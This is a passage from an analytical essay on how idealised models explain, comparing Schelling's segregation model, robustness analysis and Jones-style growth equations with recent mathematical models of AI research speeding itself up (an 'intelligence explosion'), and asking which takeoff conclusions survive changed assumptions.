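Using the coins to explain segregation in Detroit is much harder. Surveys have found that many Americans want their own group to be in the majority where they live, which is a stronger preference than the one in Schelling's model. Some researchers attribute segregation to housing discrimination instead, and as of 2006 nobody had the data to estimate the separate effects of preferences and discrimination in real cities. Detroit would probably have been segregated even if nobody there had ever had Schelling's mild preference. If so, that preference doesn't explain why the city is segregated.

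### Credible worlds and menus of explanations

Sugden, a theoretical economist, thinks Schelling was offering more than a counterexample. He reads Schelling as claiming that people often have mild preferences about their neighbours, that segregation often occurs, and that these preferences tend to cause it. The model is meant to support the causal claim, but it is not obvious how an imaginary city could be evidence about a real one.

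Sugden argues that we already reason from some cities to others. If we found segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit, we would expect it in Cleveland, because we assume similar forces are at work there. He suggests that we can reason from model cities in the same way if the model is credible, meaning that we can accept it as a description of how the world could be. He compares it with a realistic novel, in which the people are invented but must not act out of character. The model's assumptions have to fit together. If its agents are brilliant calculators in one place and follow crude rules of thumb in another, the model looks cobbled together to get a result. The assumptions must also fit what we know about causes in the real world, but they need not match any particular city.

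Sugden argues that because model cities and real cities show the same effects, it is credible that they have the same causes. A takeoff modeller can point to a shared cause, since AI already helps with AI research, but she can't point to a shared effect, because no takeoff has happened. She can argue only that the cause would tend to produce the effect in reality because it does so in her model. This conditional projection has less support than Sugden's conclusion about cities.

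Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2014), in *Understanding with theoretical models*, think we should judge such a model together with the other models that bear on the same question. They argue that each model in this cluster adds to a menu of possible explanations. They also distinguish causal scenarios from causal mechanism schemes. A scenario gives the causes of a particular case, such as segregation in Detroit. A scheme is an abstract pattern that might form part of many scenarios, and Schelling's model supplies one.

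Suppose an investigator finds a sharply segregated city with no law or policy that explains it. If she considers only official policy and strong prejudice as possible causes, she will conclude that the residents are strongly prejudiced. If she also considers Schelling's model, she has to find out what the residents want before she can conclude that. Even if prejudice turns out to be the cause, she understands the city better because she has ruled out an alternative she would otherwise have missed.

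A menu of possible explanations doesn't show how likely each one is, and modellers can easily add more. How to assess the value of how-possibly explanations is an open question, according to Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien's *How-possibly explanations in economics*. A menu is most useful when an investigator can then eliminate items, for example with a survey. It is less useful for choosing between explanations of an event that hasn't left any evidence.

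### Dispositions that never show

Toy models are very simple, highly idealised models used to understand one relation. The philosophers Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann distinguish embedded toy models, which come from a well-confirmed theory, from those that do not. For example, physicists can model a falling stone without air because they know how air resistance combines with gravity and can therefore tell how much leaving it out affects the result. The three philosophers think that, under certain conditions, an embedded toy model lets us understand how things actually work.

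Schelling's model is autonomous because it is not based on such a theory. Nobody knows the laws by which mild preferences combine with discrimination, incomes and everything else that affects where people live. The three philosophers conclude that the model gives only how-possibly understanding. They think this is still useful because it can teach us what is possible, help people grasp an idea and be a step towards an actual explanation.

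James Nguyen reads the model more generously. He thinks we should translate its result into the claim that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours is susceptible to segregation. That claim can be true of Chicago even if other causes override the susceptibility, so Nguyen thinks it plausible that the model goes beyond how-possibly explanation.

Verreault-Julien's formula allows for a position in between. A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances, and a thing can have one without ever showing it. Suppose a roof has a weak beam and would collapse under heavy snow, but a gas explosion destroys the house in July. The roof did collapse and the beam was weak, but the roof didn't collapse because of the beam. Similarly, Chicago may be segregated, and mild preferences may be able to segregate a city, although Chicago isn't segregated because of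 them. In the formula, $p$ and $q$ are then both true, and only the "because" is hypothetical. Nguyen would be right that the model describes a real disposition, and the other three would be right that it gives only a how-possibly explanation.

With takeoff, $p$ may never become true either. AI research may already be disposed to accelerate by itself once AI contributes enough to it. If so, a model could describe that disposition correctly even if a pause or a shortage of chips prevented takeoff for good. Such a claim can be too easy to make, since almost anything could happen in some conceivable circumstances. Its value depends on how close those circumstances are to our own.

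A blocked disposition can sometimes explain what blocks it. Sugden's other example is the economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. Suppose that cars are worth between 0 and 2,000 dollars to their owners, spread evenly, and that each car is worth 50 percent more to a buyer. Only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of 1,000 dollars, owners offer only the cars worth less than that to them, which are worth an average of 500 dollars to the owners and 750 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same happens at every other price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If the owners didn't know the quality of their cars either, the average car would be worth 1,000 dollars to them and 1,500 to buyers, and trade would go ahead.

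Real used-car markets haven't vanished. Akerlof discussed institutions that counteract the problem in various markets, such as guarantees, brand names and the certification of doctors. Sugden takes him to be claiming that some markets would be like the model if they lacked these institutions, and that the model therefore explains why the institutions exist. So a model of an event that doesn't happen could explain the precautions people take against it. But Sugden also points out that a follower of Karl Popper, who wanted theories to risk refutation, would see Akerlof as counting both the markets that resemble his model and the ones that don't in its favour. To avoid this, someone would need separate evidence that the precautions make the difference, such as a finding that trade shrinks where sellers can't offer guarantees.

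### Do such models only feel explanatory?

Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott have argued that models of this kind do not explain, but only seem to. Alexandrova had earlier described models as open formulae, or templates for causal claims. Schelling's model, for example, might provide the template "in cities of a certain kind, mild preferences cause segregation". An investigator must specify which kind of city and establish that the claim holds in the case at hand before it explains anything.

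People who think Schelling gave a how-possibly explanation can accept all of this about Detroit and reply that the model still explains how mild preferences could be enough to produce segregation. Aydinonat also finds the two camps closer than they seem. Philosophers who hold that models explain keep having to bring in the user's interpretation, commentary and purposes. He thinks it is more promising to treat models as tools that people use in explaining. I find the how-possibly reply convincing for segregation, where people can go on to test completed claims. It is weaker for takeoff, because the claim that would explain the event can't be completed until there is an event, and before then a reader may have only the feeling of having understood it.

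Verreault-Julien (2021), in *Factive inferentialism and the puzzle of model-based explanation*, argues that using a model to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different is not enough to show that the model represents the world accurately. For takeoff, nobody can yet check whether the most important of these conclusions are correct.

The term "minimal model" has two meanings. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice use it for models that explain a pattern shared by very different systems, such as the roughly equal numbers of males and females in many species. They argue that these models explain the pattern because there is an account of why the differences between the systems don't matter. Till Grüne-Yanoff uses the term for models that don't claim to resemble anything in the real world, and he thinks we can learn from those too. Roberto Fumagalli objects that the defenders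 of such models haven't said what it is about them that lets us learn about real things. Grüne-Yanoff answers that Schelling's model helps refute a claim of necessity. One possible city where segregation arises without racist preferences is enough to disprove the claim that it can arise only from them.

That answer works only if the model city is possible. Sugden's followers say that its credibility is evidence of its possibility. Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, disputes this with examples from fiction. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for future crimes that psychics have foreseen. The story is coherent, although seeing the future may be impossible. A reader in the early twentieth century might also have found a story credible if it featured a machine that disturbs the ether, the medium that many physicists then thought carried light.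 If models are credible in the way that novels are, some credible models may describe impossible systems.

Sjölin Wirling considers two ways to defend the appeal to credibility. One is to define a special kind of credibility that only possible models have. But then the comparison with novels no longer helps, and we would need some other reason to think we can recognise this kind. The other is to trust judgements of credibility only from people with the right background knowledge. The defender then has to say what that knowledge is and how people get it. For Schelling's model, it can't be a theory of segregation, because autonomous toy models are useful precisely where no such theory exists. Knowledge of the laws of nature isn't enough either, because it was already clear that segregation without strong prejudice is compatible with physics. The interesting question was whether it is possible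 in a more restricted sense, for people and cities something like ours, and Sjölin Wirling complains that philosophers haven't said what that sense is.

Her challenge doesn't show that Schelling was wrong. We know a good deal about how people choose where to live, even without a theory, and many of us recognise the mild preference. Takeoff modellers have less knowledge of this kind to draw on. Showing that no law of physics forbids a takeoff would settle little, since the dispute is mostly about what is possible with the chips, electricity, data and research methods that AI companies will have. Judging that requires knowledge of AI research that people can't get from the model.

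## What do models of AI takeoff explain?

A takeoff model can show which facts about AI research would determine whether that research will start to speed itself up, but it can't establish by itself whether this will happen. The earliest argument for a takeoff left out one of these facts. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than we can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

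Good's premises don't determine how long each step takes, so they are consistent with progress that speeds up or slows down. A better machine is a better designer, but it may also face a harder design problem, because its predecessors have already made the easier improvements. Suppose each machine is twice as good at design as the one before, and the first takes a year to design its successor. If each design needs three times as much work as the last, the second machine takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Progress slows down, although every machine is better than its predecessor. If each design needs only one and a half times as much work, the second machine takes nine months and the third takes less than seven, and the total time never exceeds four years, however many machines are built.

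### Jones's equation

Economists had already had to work out what happens when discoveries get harder. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted this. He proposed a model in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. Its central equation is

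$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot{A}$ is how much it rises per year, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ sets how productive that labour is. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, represents duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent $\beta$, which is above zero, represents ideas getting harder to find.

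Dividing both sides by $A$ gives technology's growth rate, $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as technology improves. If $\beta$ is 0.5, for example, the rate halves each time $A$ quadruples. An economy can keep growing steadily only by adding researchers. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are equal, technology can keep growing by 3 per cent a year as long as the number of researchers also grows by 3 per cent a year.

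The equation offers a possible explanation for why AI algorithms have improved steadily. Companies may have kept up the pace by adding staff and chips as each improvement became harder to find. If so, the steady trend is weak evidence of what would happen if companies stopped adding them.

### Replacing the researchers with AI

Takeoff modellers adapt the equation by changing who does the research. The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the derivation. Let $A$ now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let $C$ be the computing power that a company devotes to research. If AI does all the work, research labour is $L = CA$, and Jones's equation becomes

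$$\dot{A} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If $C$ stays fixed, we can write $k$ for $\delta C^{\lambda}$ and $r$ for $1 + \lambda - \beta$, which leaves

$$\dot{A} = kA^{r}$$

Each gain in efficiency now also enlarges the workforce that looks for the next one. The value of $r$ is above 1 when the larger workforce adds more to progress than the growing difficulty takes away ($\lambda > \beta$), and below 1 when it adds less.

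Suppose $A$ starts at 1, $k$ is 1 per year and $\lambda$ is 0.8. Then $\beta$ values of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 give $r$ values of 0.8, 1 and 1.2. With $t$ in years, $A$ is $e^{t}$ when $r = 1$ and $[1 + (1-r)t]^{1/(1-r)}$ otherwise.

| Year | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

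All three cases start with a growth rate of 100 per cent a year. By year four the rate has fallen to 56 per cent in the first case and risen to 500 per cent in the third. Yet after one year the levels are so close that they would be hard to distinguish with noisy measurements.

The constant $k$ only sets the pace. If we double it, the runaway case becomes infinite after two and a half years instead of five, but the growth rate in the first case still fades. In this model, a company that buys a larger fixed stock of chips makes the same progress sooner, but it can't turn fading growth into runaway growth, because that depends only on $r$. The model therefore explains how progress could slow down even if AI took over all of AI research, which Good's argument seemed to rule out.

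"Fading" here describes the growth rate. Even when $r$ is 0.8, $A$ itself rises without limit, though Ord points out that this unlimited rise is a by-product of the equation's form. A modeller who expects a ceiling can add a term for it, as in $\dot{A} = kA - kA^2/K$, where $A$ levels off at $K$. The ceiling might come from silicon chips, neural networks or a lack of training data, and it could be far below the limits of intelligence itself.

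The infinity in year five isn't meant literally either. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes $A$ would become infinite, and he notes that the infinite case is much harder to reach once a model includes the time each round of improvement takes. He thinks the simple model would still succeed if it fitted a large range of capabilities better than an equally simple alternative and explained why they were rising so fast. I think this standard is right, since we don't reject exponential models of bacterial growth just because the dish eventually fills up. But although we know roughly when the dish will fill up, we don't know where the takeoff equation would stop working.

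### Adding up the feedback loops

The exponent $r$ summarises a research process in one number. Cunningham and colleagues break that process into parts, drawing each quantity as a point, with an arrow wherever one quantity affects another. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output caused by a one per cent change in the input.

Their core loop runs from more efficient algorithms to more capable AI and back. There is also a direct loop, because the algorithms that researchers have already found can make the next improvement easier or harder to find. To get the strength of a loop, we multiply the elasticities along it. To get the total, we add up the loops. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

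$$s + pq > 1$$

where $s$ is the strength of the direct loop, $p$ is the effect of efficiency on capability and $q$ is the effect of capability on the rate of improvement.

Suppose $s$ is 0.5, $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.75. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, which raises the yearly improvement in efficiency by 0.6 per cent. The direct loop adds another 0.5 per cent, so the total is 1.1. The threshold is one because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the current level of efficiency. With a total of 1.1, the yearly improvement rises by a larger percentage than the level does, so the growth rate goes up, whereas a total of 0.9 would make it go down.

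Ord's exponent is a special case of this sum. In his equation, the direct loop has a strength of $1 - \beta$. The other loop runs from efficiency to AI labour, with an elasticity of 1, and from labour to improvement, with an elasticity of $\lambda$, so its strength is $\lambda$. The two strengths add up to $1 + \lambda - \beta$, which is $r$.

The method also avoids part of the problem that AI capability has no natural unit. If we replaced a capability index with its square, $p$ would double and $q$ would halve, but the strength of the loop would stay the same. So we don't need to know the "right" scale for capability to say whether the core loop is strong enough, as long as we use the same scale for both arrows.

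Cunningham and colleagues admit that nobody knows what function describes how researchers, AI and computing power combine to produce better algorithms, but they say they need only the elasticity, which someone might be able to measure without understanding the function. This makes the model easier to test but limits what it explains. Even with a measured elasticity, the model is still a mechanism sketch. We could learn from the elasticity that AI progress is accelerating today without knowing how AI is helping or how long it will keep helping.

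### Bottlenecks and growth spurts

How long AI can keep speeding up research depends partly on what else the research needs. Suppose a project takes 30 days of programming, then 10 days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 13 days instead of 40, and even with instantaneous programming it would take 10. At first, 1 per cent faster programming speeds up the whole project by 0.75 per cent. Once programming is ten times faster, the same improvement speeds it up by only 0.23 per cent. If programming speed rises in proportion to capability, $q$ in the earlier example falls from 0.75 to 0.23 and the total falls from 1.1 to about 0.7, so the acceleration ends even though ideas are no harder to find than the model already assumed.

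Cunningham and colleagues discuss several inputs that could have this effect: human judgement about what to study, computing power to run experiments or AI researchers, data, and computing power for training. A shortage of one input matters less if others can make up for it. Cleverer AI might need fewer experiments because it chooses them better. In the example, that would shorten the 10 days as well as the 30.

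Training is a more awkward case because some algorithms help only when a company trains very large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute stays at 100, raising efficiency from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, and any further gain in efficiency has no effect. They take this possibility seriously because Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress mostly benefited large-scale training. But they suggest that researchers may have found such algorithms because computing power was growing and they wanted to improve large-scale training. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for different algorithms.

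AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Imagine that training a model has two steps, each of which uses one unit of compute, and that AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement cuts the total compute from 2 units to 1.1, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 1.01, a further gain of only about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because a component is close to its limit. If the low-level routines that run on a chip already use half of its capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as efficient. During a spurt the elasticities could add up to more than one, so a researcher who measured them correctly could still be wrong to expect a lasting takeoff.

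Even a lasting acceleration might leave most of the world's work unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities are part of the loop, so AI could keep getting better at optimising code while making slow progress at running a building site. Broad capabilities accelerate only if gains in algorithms keep carrying over to them strongly enough. That could happen if a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn new skills from very few examples. But the equation for the core loop gives no reason to expect such a discovery, so a modeller who predicts a transformed economy has to argue for it separately.

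### Davidson's compute-centred model

The question of whether the loop sustains itself has partly replaced the more ambitious question of when takeoff will happen. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which Cunningham and colleagues describe as an early formal model of takeoff, Tom Davidson tried to forecast dates. He first estimated how much computing it would take, with the algorithms of the time, to train an AI that could do every cognitive task people were paid for. His best guess was $10^{36}$ basic arithmetic operations, and 10,000 times fewer for an AI that could do 20 per cent of the tasks. The model then projected spending, hardware and software until AI met each requirement. In the model, AI attracted more investment and sped up further progress as it automated more tasks. With Davidson's preferred inputs, AI could do all the tasks by about 2040,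 roughly three and a half years after it could do 20 per cent of them.

A critic who read the model's code found that raising the computing requirement for the hardest tasks to 1,000 times Davidson's assumption, while leaving the requirement for the first 20 per cent of tasks unchanged, made the easiest tasks easier to automate. We would have no obvious reason to expect this, but the code calculated every other requirement from these two requirements, so widening the gap between them also widened the gaps below. The requirement for automating 5 per cent of tasks fell to about a twelfth of its former value. In the model, investors wake up to AI when it can do 6 per cent of tasks, and this now happened about two and a half years sooner.

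The critic rewrote those lines of code, but a harder problem remained. One of Davidson's main results is that, for a fixed difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means that full automation comes earlier. In the model, this happens because a wider gap lets AI start automating work sooner, and that work speeds up the rest. To conclude that it also happens in the world, we have to assume that whatever slows the takeoff doesn't affect anything else. If the cause were an obstacle that also made AI a poorer substitute for human researchers, the result could reverse. When the critic changed several inputs together to represent such a case, Davidson's own model gave a slower takeoff and later full automation. The relationships between the model's variables explain AI progress only if the real variables depend on one another in the same way.

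Several models in 2025 used Jones's equation more directly. Some, including two that Davidson co-wrote, were built to test whether software progress would accelerate once AI research was fully automated. In 2026 Davidson and three co-authors generalised the approach to networks of feedback loops, and Cunningham and colleagues built on that work. The networks can again include the investment loop, which in principle could sustain an acceleration without better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the core loop. The newer models omit most of the dates but state a condition for acceleration that readers can check step by step. I think that makes them more useful for explanation, though less useful to policymakers who want to know how many years they have.

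### What is growing?

All these results depend on what $A$ stands for. In the standard model it is efficiency, so Ord remarks that the model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. If $A$ rises a thousandfold, the same chips can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research time to make itself more intelligent.

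It works as a lower bound only if the copies can already do all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, and it is also hard to believe of a million copies of an AI that can't tell a promising experiment from a hopeless one.

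Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. He defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If a laboratory has 100 human researchers and AI can do half of the tasks, the humans can put twice as much effort into each remaining task. How much this helps depends on how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. At a middling value of 0.5, the laboratory can never do more research than 400 unaided humans, even with unlimited AI labour, because the tasks left to humans limit its output.

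Now suppose AI can do nearly all the tasks, but the laboratory's chips supply only as much labour as 100 researchers. The total can't exceed the work of 200 researchers, because wider abilities only spread the same computing power over more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency has to improve fast enough to supply the labour, and capability has to improve fast enough to remove the human bottleneck. The slower of the two determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

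In his notation the efficiency condition is $\lambda\eta/\beta > 1$, where $\eta$ is the percentage gain in efficiency from a one per cent rise in the overall level of AI technology. This ratio differs from Ord's $r$. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, $\beta$ at 0.6 and $\eta$ at 1, the ratio is 1.33 and $r$ is 1.2. But when $\eta$ is 1, both cross the threshold where $\lambda$ equals $\beta$. Tadepalli adds the second condition, on capability. If he is right, a model that tracks only efficiency could predict a takeoff that never happens, because a few tasks that AI can't do are blocking progress.

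Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. The share of tasks that only humans can do never reaches zero in it, so it can't describe fully automated research. It also counts doing a task better as a gain in efficiency, so an AI that chose research directions far more wisely than any human could look the same as one that chose them adequately but very efficiently. Tadepalli acknowledges that this excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is roughly what Good had in mind.

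A modeller who wanted $A$ to stand for intelligence itself would have to choose a scale, and the choice can change the apparent shape of progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, so it is equally correct to say that the programs have improved exponentially on that measure.

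Some scales can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system fails once in every ten tasks, then once in a hundred, then once in a thousand. Its success rate goes from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent. If it stopped failing altogether, the average number of tasks between failures would become infinite, but the success rate would only rise from 99.9 to 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI system never failed at the kinds of task in METR's suite, however long they were. The system could still be bad at learning from a few examples or having new ideas.

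## Which conclusions about takeoff survive a change of assumptions?

When the exponent $r$ is above 1 in Ord's version of Jones's equation, AI efficiency becomes infinite on a definite date. This infinity might come from the feedback in AI research itself, or only from the equation chosen to represent it. A modeller can find out by representing the feedback with a different equation and checking whether efficiency still becomes infinite.

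Population biologists have worked this way for decades. Like takeoff modellers, they use models full of false simplifications and have no settled theory to tell them how much harm each one does. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He called a result that they all share a robust theorem, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned this remark into a procedure. His main example is a model of predators and prey that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised independently:

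$$\frac{dV}{dt} = gV - aVP \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP$$

Here $V$ is the number of prey, $P$ the number of predators, $g$ the growth rate of the prey and $m$ the death rate of the predators. The constant $a$ measures how readily predators catch prey, and $b$ is the number of new predators each catch supports. Both populations cycle endlessly around averages of $m/(ab)$ prey and $g/a$ predators.

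Suppose $g$ is 0.5, $m$ is 0.2, $a$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.1, which gives averages of 200 prey and 50 predators. A farmer then sprays a pesticide that kills both, so $g$ falls to 0.4 and $m$ rises to 0.3. The averages become 300 prey and 40 predators. If the prey are the pest, the spraying has made the problem worse. Ecologists call this result the Volterra principle.

The model falsely assumes that prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. If we add a limit of 1,000 prey, the endless cycles disappear, so they depended on the false assumption. But spraying still raises the number of prey from 200 to 300 and lowers the number of predators from 40 to 28. The principle also holds if there is a limit to how much each predator can eat.

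The modeller then looks for the structure that produces the shared result. In these models, the growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey. She interprets this as a claim about real animals and looks for conditions under which it would not hold. She concludes that, other things being equal, if a real system has this structure, a general pesticide will favour the prey. To apply this to a particular field, she still has to show that the field has the structure and that nothing else overrides the effect.

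### Can false models support a conclusion by agreeing?

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If we know that at least one of the models is true, then anything they all imply is true. But modellers use robustness analysis when they know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any is true, and in those cases their agreement doesn't show that a shared conclusion is true.

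Weisberg accepts the logic but thinks the support comes from evidence ecologists already have that equations of this kind can represent real populations. Robustness analysis helps them find a mathematical link between structure and result, but does not confirm it. Their existing evidence justifies treating the link as a likely causal one.

In *Economics as robustness analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2007) defend the method for economics, where theory doesn't tell modellers which simplifications are harmful. They argue that if a result survives when we replace a false assumption, the assumption's falsity is no reason to reject the result. This seems right, and it is more modest than the claim Orzack and Sober attacked. For example, the fact that no habitat can feed unlimited prey is a good objection to the endless cycles but not to the Volterra principle.

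In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, the same three philosophers compare the method to reaching one result by several independent means. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova doubt that models offer this independence, because models usually share assumptions. In *Buyer beware* they call the power of robustness analysis "greatly exaggerated" but recommend it as a method of discovery. Levins himself expected models to share some assumptions. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) quote a longer version of his remark, in which the models have different simplifications but "a common biological assumption". Comparing models that differ only in their simplifications can't test the assumption they share.

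Suppose each of five models has a one-in-five chance of giving the wrong result because of a false assumption. If the five assumptions are unrelated, the chance that all five models are wrong is 1 in 3,125. If all five rely on the same doubtful assumption, the chance is still one in five.

Many takeoff models descend from Jones's 1995 model. Tadepalli lists three works from 2025 that use a Jones-style model, including one by Kokotajlo's group. Cunningham and colleagues also take their basic model from Jones, but let its elasticities change over time. Tadepalli replaces Jones's single measure of research labour but keeps his equation for how research turns into progress. In all these models, acceleration depends on whether the feedback from AI to research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Because this condition comes from the same equation each time, the models' agreement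 adds little to what one of them would show alone.

Varying a model's inputs doesn't test its equations. Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of six inputs, and 49 per cent of them produced a self-sustaining acceleration. He warns that this figure isn't the probability that such an acceleration will happen. Every draw used the same equations, so the result reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the equations themselves.

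### A different equation for the same feedback

Ord varies the equations. Jones's family of models uses a power law, $\dot{A} = kA^r$. Under that assumption, growth that is faster than exponential always becomes infinite in finite time. Tadepalli's conditions for an explosion are therefore also his conditions for infinite growth. Ord points out that this need not hold for other equations, such as

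$$\dot{A} = A \log A$$

The growth rate, $\dot{A}/A$, is now $\log A$, which rises with $A$. Growth is therefore faster than exponential, but $A$ is finite at every date.

We can see the difference by timing the doublings. Suppose $A$ starts at 2 and we measure time in years. If $\dot{A} = A^2$, the first doubling takes three months and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into six months. If $\dot{A} = A \log A$, with natural logarithms, the first three doublings take about 8, 5 and 3.5 months. The doublings keep getting shorter, but so slowly that the total time grows without limit. A hundred doublings take 4.6 years and a thousand take 6.9.

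The general test is to add up the time needed for each small gain:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

where $f(A)$ is the rate of progress at level $A$. If the total is finite, $A$ becomes infinite at $t^*$, provided that $f(A)$ stays above zero all the way up. The condition covers the whole climb, so nobody can check it by measuring $f$ over the short stretch seen so far.

The logarithm might arise simply because each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of researchers, $A$, grows. If each one's productivity is proportional to $\log A$, their combined productivity is proportional to $A \log A$. Ord admits that few equations fall between exponential and infinite growth, and that a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas could push progress out of this range. He would regard such growth as little more than a curiosity if time in the model ran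 as smoothly as the equations assume.

### Improvement in rounds

AI research improves in steps, because someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time. His examples range from seconds, for redesigning the software around a model, to decades, for replacing the machines that print chips. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume also rises in steps, but each lasts only about a tenth of a second, so we can safely ignore them, unlike steps that last months.

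Suppose every round takes three months and adds $A^2$ to $A$. Starting from 2, $A$ grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million within a year. It always stays finite, because only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. If $A$ instead grows continuously at a rate of $A^2$ per three months, it becomes infinite after about six weeks.

An infinity can return if the rounds get shorter. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th round and $\Delta A_n$ the improvement it brings. Ord's theorem states that

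$$A \text{ becomes infinite in finite time} \iff \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

For improvement to become infinite in a finite time, infinitely many rounds must fit into that time, and their improvements must add up to more than any finite amount. If the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they get shorter, but their total length grows without limit, so no finite improvement per round would be enough. With rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, all of them fit into two years, and an improvement of one unit per round would be enough.

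Ord illustrates this with a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems take over the research behind it. After the first doubling, these systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The two after that take six months and three months, and with the time halving at each step, infinitely many doublings fit within four years.

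Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The floor is invented, but it shows what the infinity depends on:

| Doublings completed | Computing speed | Years taken, no floor | Years taken, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 256 times | 3.98 | 4.75 |
| 12 | 4,096 times | 3.999 | 5.75 |
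| 20 | about 1 million times | just under 4 | 7.75 |

For the first three and three-quarter years, the two versions are identical and grow faster than exponentially. After that, the version with a floor grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year, which would still be extraordinary. But a real programme would also need more labour and money for each doubling, which Solomonoff's example leaves out.

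Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that progress starts out exponential at human speed, accelerates while automation shortens each generation, and becomes exponential again, at machine speed, once generations can't get much shorter. Eventually it levels off at some ceiling. Growth never becomes infinite in this account, but it is still faster than exponential for a period. Such a period can also occur in many other versions, as long as each generation still makes possible a larger or quicker one.

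We also couldn't infer from accelerating growth alone that the level will reach infinity in a finite time. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the level after $t$ months would be roughly proportional to $e^{0.05t^2}$, which is finite for every $t$. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, because these would show whether each round is still shorter than the last.

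If we change how we measure capability instead of how it grows, the conclusion that capability becomes infinite on some date is more robust than the conclusion that it grows faster than exponentially. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. But if a quantity grows as $e^{e^t}$, its logarithm is $e^t$, which is only exponential. "Faster than exponential" therefore survives changes to the equation only if we keep the same measure, such as how much research a chip can do.

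Worry about takeoff may not require even the milder conclusion. Ord notes that AI could make research ten times faster without changing the shape of progress. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade did before, and people would have little extra time to react.

### Weak links

Other assumptions concern how much the work that AI can't do holds back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy in which every task is to some degree essential. If AI performed some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed, total output would rise by a factor of

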